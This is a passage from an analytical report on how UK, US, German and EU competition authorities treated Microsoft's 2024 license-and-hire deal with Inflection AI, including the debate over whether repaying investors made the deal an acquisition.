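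The price could also have been evidence that Microsoft acquired an enterprise. Under the CMA's guidance, paying more than the transferred assets are worth suggests that the buyer is also getting goodwill, which is one sign of an enterprise. This argument seems clearly to apply to the license fee, which Microsoft paid for rights it said it wanted as legal protection. The decision cites the surrounding paragraphs of the guidance but not the one on price. However, the CMA wrote that the combination of the team and the other assets was "key to the value of the Transaction", and it redacted a quotation about that value from a presentation to Microsoft's board. The unredacted decision may therefore contain more about the price.

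The section titled "Inflection investors" is three paragraphs long and partly redacted. The readable parts describe how Inflection considered selling to businesses, how Suleyman wanted something that the CMA redacted, and how the company then decided that the deal was right. The main source is a call on 21 June 2024 with someone whose name is also redacted. This person may have been speaking for the company, because the CMA cites a call on the same date under "Inflection's submissions", although the section's title suggests an investor. A correction at the end of the decision changes one sentence to describe what Suleyman wanted instead of what Microsoft wanted, so at least some of the redacted text is about his plans and not about money.

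The three redacted steps that Inflection took at the same time as the deal could include a payment to shareholders. They could equally be changes to its board, staff or computing contracts, since the passage comes in an account of how Inflection operated after the deal. The CMA usually left "USD" in front of the gap when it removed a price. No currency appears next to any of these three gaps, so the passage cannot be used to confirm the payout.

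## US, German and EU scrutiny from 2024 to 2026

### The FTC inquiry

In June 2024, a month before the CMA opened its formal investigation, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent subpoenas to Microsoft and Inflection. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Microsoft's Deal With AI Firm Inflection, WSJ Says* (2024), the agency was asking how the companies had negotiated the deal and whether they had structured it to avoid scrutiny. The inquiry therefore concerned whether Microsoft should have notified the government of the deal in advance, a question the FTC could decide without finding that the deal had harmed competition.

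Microsoft told GeekWire that it took its reporting obligations seriously and was confident it had complied with them. It said the agreements had allowed it to recruit a team for Copilot while Inflection continued its independent business as an AI studio.

Inflection's chief operating officer went further, telling the Journal that Inflection was "wholly independent" and that "Microsoft has no investment in our company" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *The Rise of the Pracquisition*). Yet Microsoft had helped lead Inflection's second funding round a year earlier. If the remark was literally true, Microsoft had given up its shares by June 2024, perhaps in a buyback. The officer may have meant only that Microsoft bought no shares as part of the March deal.

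### The US notification law

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing a large acquisition, and then to wait, initially for up to 30 days. Fridman (2026) explains in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that Congress passed the law because separating merged companies is much harder than blocking a merger beforehand. In March 2024 the minimum deal size for notification was about $119.5 million, and Microsoft's license fee alone was more than five times that.

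But size matters only if a company acquires shares or assets. Companies do not own their employees, so hiring a competitor's staff does not ordinarily count as acquiring its assets. Authorities have also usually measured a deal's assets by accounting rules that emphasize physical property and leave out much of what a startup's staff know.

A non-exclusive license usually avoids merger review too, because the owner keeps the technology. Under 2017 guidelines, the FTC and the Justice Department apply merger analysis to exclusive licenses and to nominally non-exclusive ones that are exclusive in practice. Fridman suggests that Inflection's change of direction might support the claim that Microsoft's license was exclusive in practice. The evidence for this is weak, since Inflection kept running Pi and selling its models to businesses.

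The FTC also has a rule, 16 CFR 801.90, under which it disregards any transaction or other device used to avoid filing and applies the law to the substance of the deal. It used the rule against Canon and Toshiba in 2019. Toshiba had sold Canon a single non-voting share in a subsidiary for $6 billion, while a company created for the deal bought all the voting shares for $900 and held them until Canon could take control. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle.

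That precedent is of limited help with Inflection. Canon ended up owning the subsidiary, so the deal was plainly an acquisition once the FTC ignored the intermediate company. Microsoft would still not have owned Inflection if the FTC had ignored the license and the separate job offers. Even if the FTC proved that Microsoft chose the structure to avoid review, the agency would still have to identify the assets that Microsoft acquired.

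### The argument from repaying investors

Several legal scholars have used the payout to answer that question. Their points can be combined into one argument:

1. A startup's investors normally recover their money when it is sold or goes public.
2. Inflection's investors were to recover theirs with the help of Microsoft's license fee, which was far higher than the normal price of a non-exclusive license.
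3. The excess paid for the know-how that Microsoft gained by hiring the staff.
4. Know-how is an asset under US merger law.
5. Microsoft therefore acquired assets above the size threshold and should have notified the authorities.

The claim about investors comes mainly from *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025), a study of how startups are changing the way they return money to shareholders. *No Exit* describes such deals, which it calls "reverse acquihires," as mass departures of employees coupled with "a cloaked payoff to the startup's investors." According to the paper, the buyer makes a "suspiciously generous" payment for a license whose real purpose is to satisfy the shareholders.

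Fridman cites AI licensing deals worth between $500,000 and $50 million a year to show that the price was excessive. These are poor comparisons because they cover data rather than software, as Fridman acknowledges in a footnote. Fridman also cites the largest up-front fee for a biopharmaceutical license as of 2018, $240 million, which is less than half of Inflection's fee but comes from a different industry. Microsoft told the CMA that the license was protection against lawsuits, which is better evidence that the fee was not a market price for the models.

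Later deals offer some support for a link between license fees and repaying investors, though investors' returns varied. Hutchinson reports that Adept AI's investors got back only the $414 million they had put in after Amazon's deal with the company, and quotes an analyst who put the return from Google's deal with Character.AI at 2.5x. Broughman and colleagues note that some of Google's money went toward buying shares from Character.AI's investors and employees. At least one Adept investor, Greylock, had already been through this kind of deal as an investor in Inflection.

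The scholars differ on what the excess bought. Fridman treats it as the price of Inflection's core business, which was largely its employees' knowledge. Hutchinson sees the license fee as a way to head off investors' claims that directors and founders had failed in their duties, since the board could present the deal as a genuine sale of technology rights. If the fee served that purpose, it was not necessarily the price of an asset. Hutchinson's view could also explain why a $620 million fee accompanied a much cheaper waiver. The waiver released claims against Microsoft, while money for the investors would have made them less likely to sue Inflection's own leaders.

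Fridman bases the claim that know-how is an asset on divestiture orders, which require merging companies to sell part of their business to preserve competition. Several of these orders list know-how among the assets to be sold, and one from 2019 includes employees' "unwritten knowledge" in its definition of business information. Fridman also cites a 1960 court decision that gave "assets" a broad, practical meaning in merger law.

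Those orders show that know-how can be sold as part of a business, but not that a company acquires an asset whenever it hires people who have that know-how. Fridman accepts this limit and doubts that merger review would be appropriate if a large company hired individual employees without also paying the startup. Fridman's case therefore depends on the payment, which distinguishes the deal from ordinary competition for staff.

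### Objections to the argument

Microsoft did not receive the investors' shares. If Inflection carried out the reported buyback, the investors sold their shares to Inflection, and Microsoft gained neither votes nor a claim on future profits. This is a good argument that Microsoft did not buy the company's stock, but Microsoft may still have bought assets, and US merger law has covered asset purchases since 1950.

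Hutchinson points to another difference from an ordinary acquisition, in which shareholders normally receive a price for each share. License-and-hire deals instead direct much of the value to the people who change jobs. Inflection's payout was also reported as a multiple of the money invested, which resembles a refund more than a share price. But in a sale, venture investors often have the right to recover their investment before other shareholders are paid, so a low-priced acquisition could have produced a similar result.

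Inflection also continued to operate, as both companies emphasized. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization, makes a broader version of this objection in *Acquihires and Antitrust*. It argues that the effects of moving talent are usually too short-lived to violate merger law, and that such deals give entrepreneurs a legitimate way out of a startup. Fridman replies that requiring notification of a deal does not prohibit it, and that the authorities might have approved the Inflection deal but should have had the chance to examine it first.

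The hardest objection to answer, for anyone who treats the investor payout as proof of an acquisition, is that a company can spend its license income as it likes. Neither Microsoft nor Inflection appears to have made this argument publicly, but it follows from the purpose of merger law, which in both the US and the UK concerns what the buyer obtains. The payout can therefore be evidence of what the fee was for, but it cannot by itself make the deal an acquisition.

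That evidence would be much stronger if Microsoft and the investors had agreed on the payout in advance. Hutchinson writes, citing the Journal, that Inflection's existing investors negotiated the license fee. The CMA does not claim this in its published account. The waiver gave the investors leverage, but it does not prove that they set the fee or that Microsoft controlled how Inflection spent it.

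The scholarship adds little evidence that investors were paid. Broughman and colleagues state as fact that Inflection used Microsoft's money to pay its investors, but their source is a news article from 21 March 2024, when the payments were still a plan. Fridman relies on the same article and on Broughman and colleagues. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* repeats the claim.

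According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal urged the authorities to investigate these deals, arguing that they evade scrutiny and could further consolidate the technology industry. Their reported argument does not depend on what investors received.

No authority has publicly relied on the payout to classify the Inflection deal as a merger. The European Commission and the German cartel office, like the CMA, classified it as one based on what had moved to Microsoft.

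### The European Commission's statement

The deal's turnover was too low to require notification to the European Commission. Seven EU member states asked the Commission to review it anyway under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer some mergers to the Commission. The Netherlands was one of them. Its competition authority, ACM, said in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it had feared the deal would remove an innovative new competitor and leave consumers with fewer chatbots to choose from.

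On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that a member state could not refer a merger to the European Commission if it had no power to review the merger itself. All seven states that had asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal withdrew their requests. The European Commission (2024) announced the withdrawals on 18 September, one day before its deadline to decide whether to accept the requests.

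The Commission took no decision, but it said the agreements were a structural change in the market that "amounts to a concentration," the EU's legal term for a merger (The Star, *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*, 2024). Fridman quotes the Commission's two reasons, which were that Microsoft had obtained all the assets needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and that Inflection had announced a shift to its AI studio business.

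Inflection's shift to the studio business thus counted against the companies, although Microsoft had cited it as proof of Inflection's independence. The Commission did not explain how it weighed Inflection's continued ownership of Pi and its technology. Because the Commission never opened a review, its statement has no legal effect on this deal, but it indicates how the Commission might treat similar ones.

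### The German finding

Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, took up the question after the Commission dropped it. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, published on 29 November 2024, it concluded that hiring almost all of Inflection's employees, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, amounted to a "de facto takeover." In principle, German merger control covered the deal.

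Germany's Federal Cartel Office came closer than any other authority to addressing the investors' role. It said it had examined contracts between Microsoft and Inflection's shareholders as well as those between the two companies. It did not describe the shareholder contracts, which presumably included the waiver, and its announcement does not mention a payout.

The price mattered because Germany can review some acquisitions of companies with little revenue if the consideration exceeds €400 million, or roughly $435 million at March 2024 exchange rates. The Bundeskartellamt found that the consideration for the takeover exceeded that threshold but did not publish the amount or its components. The reported waiver and line of credit totaled only about $170 million, so the office must have counted the license fee, the employees' pay or both. Its finding suggests but does not prove that it treated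 the license fee as part of the takeover price.

The finding supports the view that Microsoft paid for a takeover, but it does not confirm that any investor was repaid, because this test does not depend on what the recipients do with the money.

The office closed its proceedings without assessing the effect on competition because German law also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few users there. According to an article on the legal blog network LexBlog, the office's guidance allows monthly active users as a measure of local activity for digital companies whose revenue is a poor indicator of their importance.

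The finding departed from earlier German practice. In 2017, the office blocked the ticket seller CTS Eventim from buying the booking agency Four Artists. Most of the agency's employees then moved to an Eventim subsidiary, and the office did not intervene. LexBlog notes that the new interpretation had not yet been tested in court. The article also mentions an investigation of the Inflection deal by Brazil's competition authority.

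### US policy up to December 2026

The FTC remained interested in license-and-hire deals after the change of administration in January 2025. In January 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency could examine hiring deals even if the companies had not filed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether such deals were attempts to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called such deals a "red flag."

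On 19 March a senior FTC staff member took a firmer legal position, arguing that these deals clearly involve acquiring assets under antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). This is essentially Fridman's conclusion, but a staff member's speech does not bind the agency or the courts.

On 25 March the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comment on the HSR filing process. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification* (2026) quotes their concern about unreported transactions with "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant," including deals that combine licenses with hiring. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warned that both kinds of deal would be hard to define without forcing companies to report many ordinary transactions. Comments closed on 26 May.

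In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed and was still studying whether its existing tools were sufficient. He did not mention Inflection in the published interview. His uncertainty is in some tension with the claim that such deals already clearly involve acquiring assets.

The authorities could challenge a completed deal under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, even if there was no duty to notify them of it. In a September 2026 article that opens with Inflection, the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of US states, argues that a startup's present market share can understate its future importance. It calls Inflection a formidable early entrant that had not been seen as struggling.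 The CMA's findings about Pi's weak growth, and Suleyman's admission that Inflection lacked an effective business model, would make that case hard to win. The authorities would also have to show that Microsoft had acquired shares or assets.

The FTC does not appear to have proposed a rule on license-and-hire deals or issued any policy that cites Inflection. Fridman found no public determination in the original inquiry as of May 2026, and no outcome appears to have become public by December. Hutchinson writes that the inquiry seems to have stalled after the change of administration, but the news article cited for this dates from August 2024, before the election. It is not known whether the FTC has closed the inquiry.
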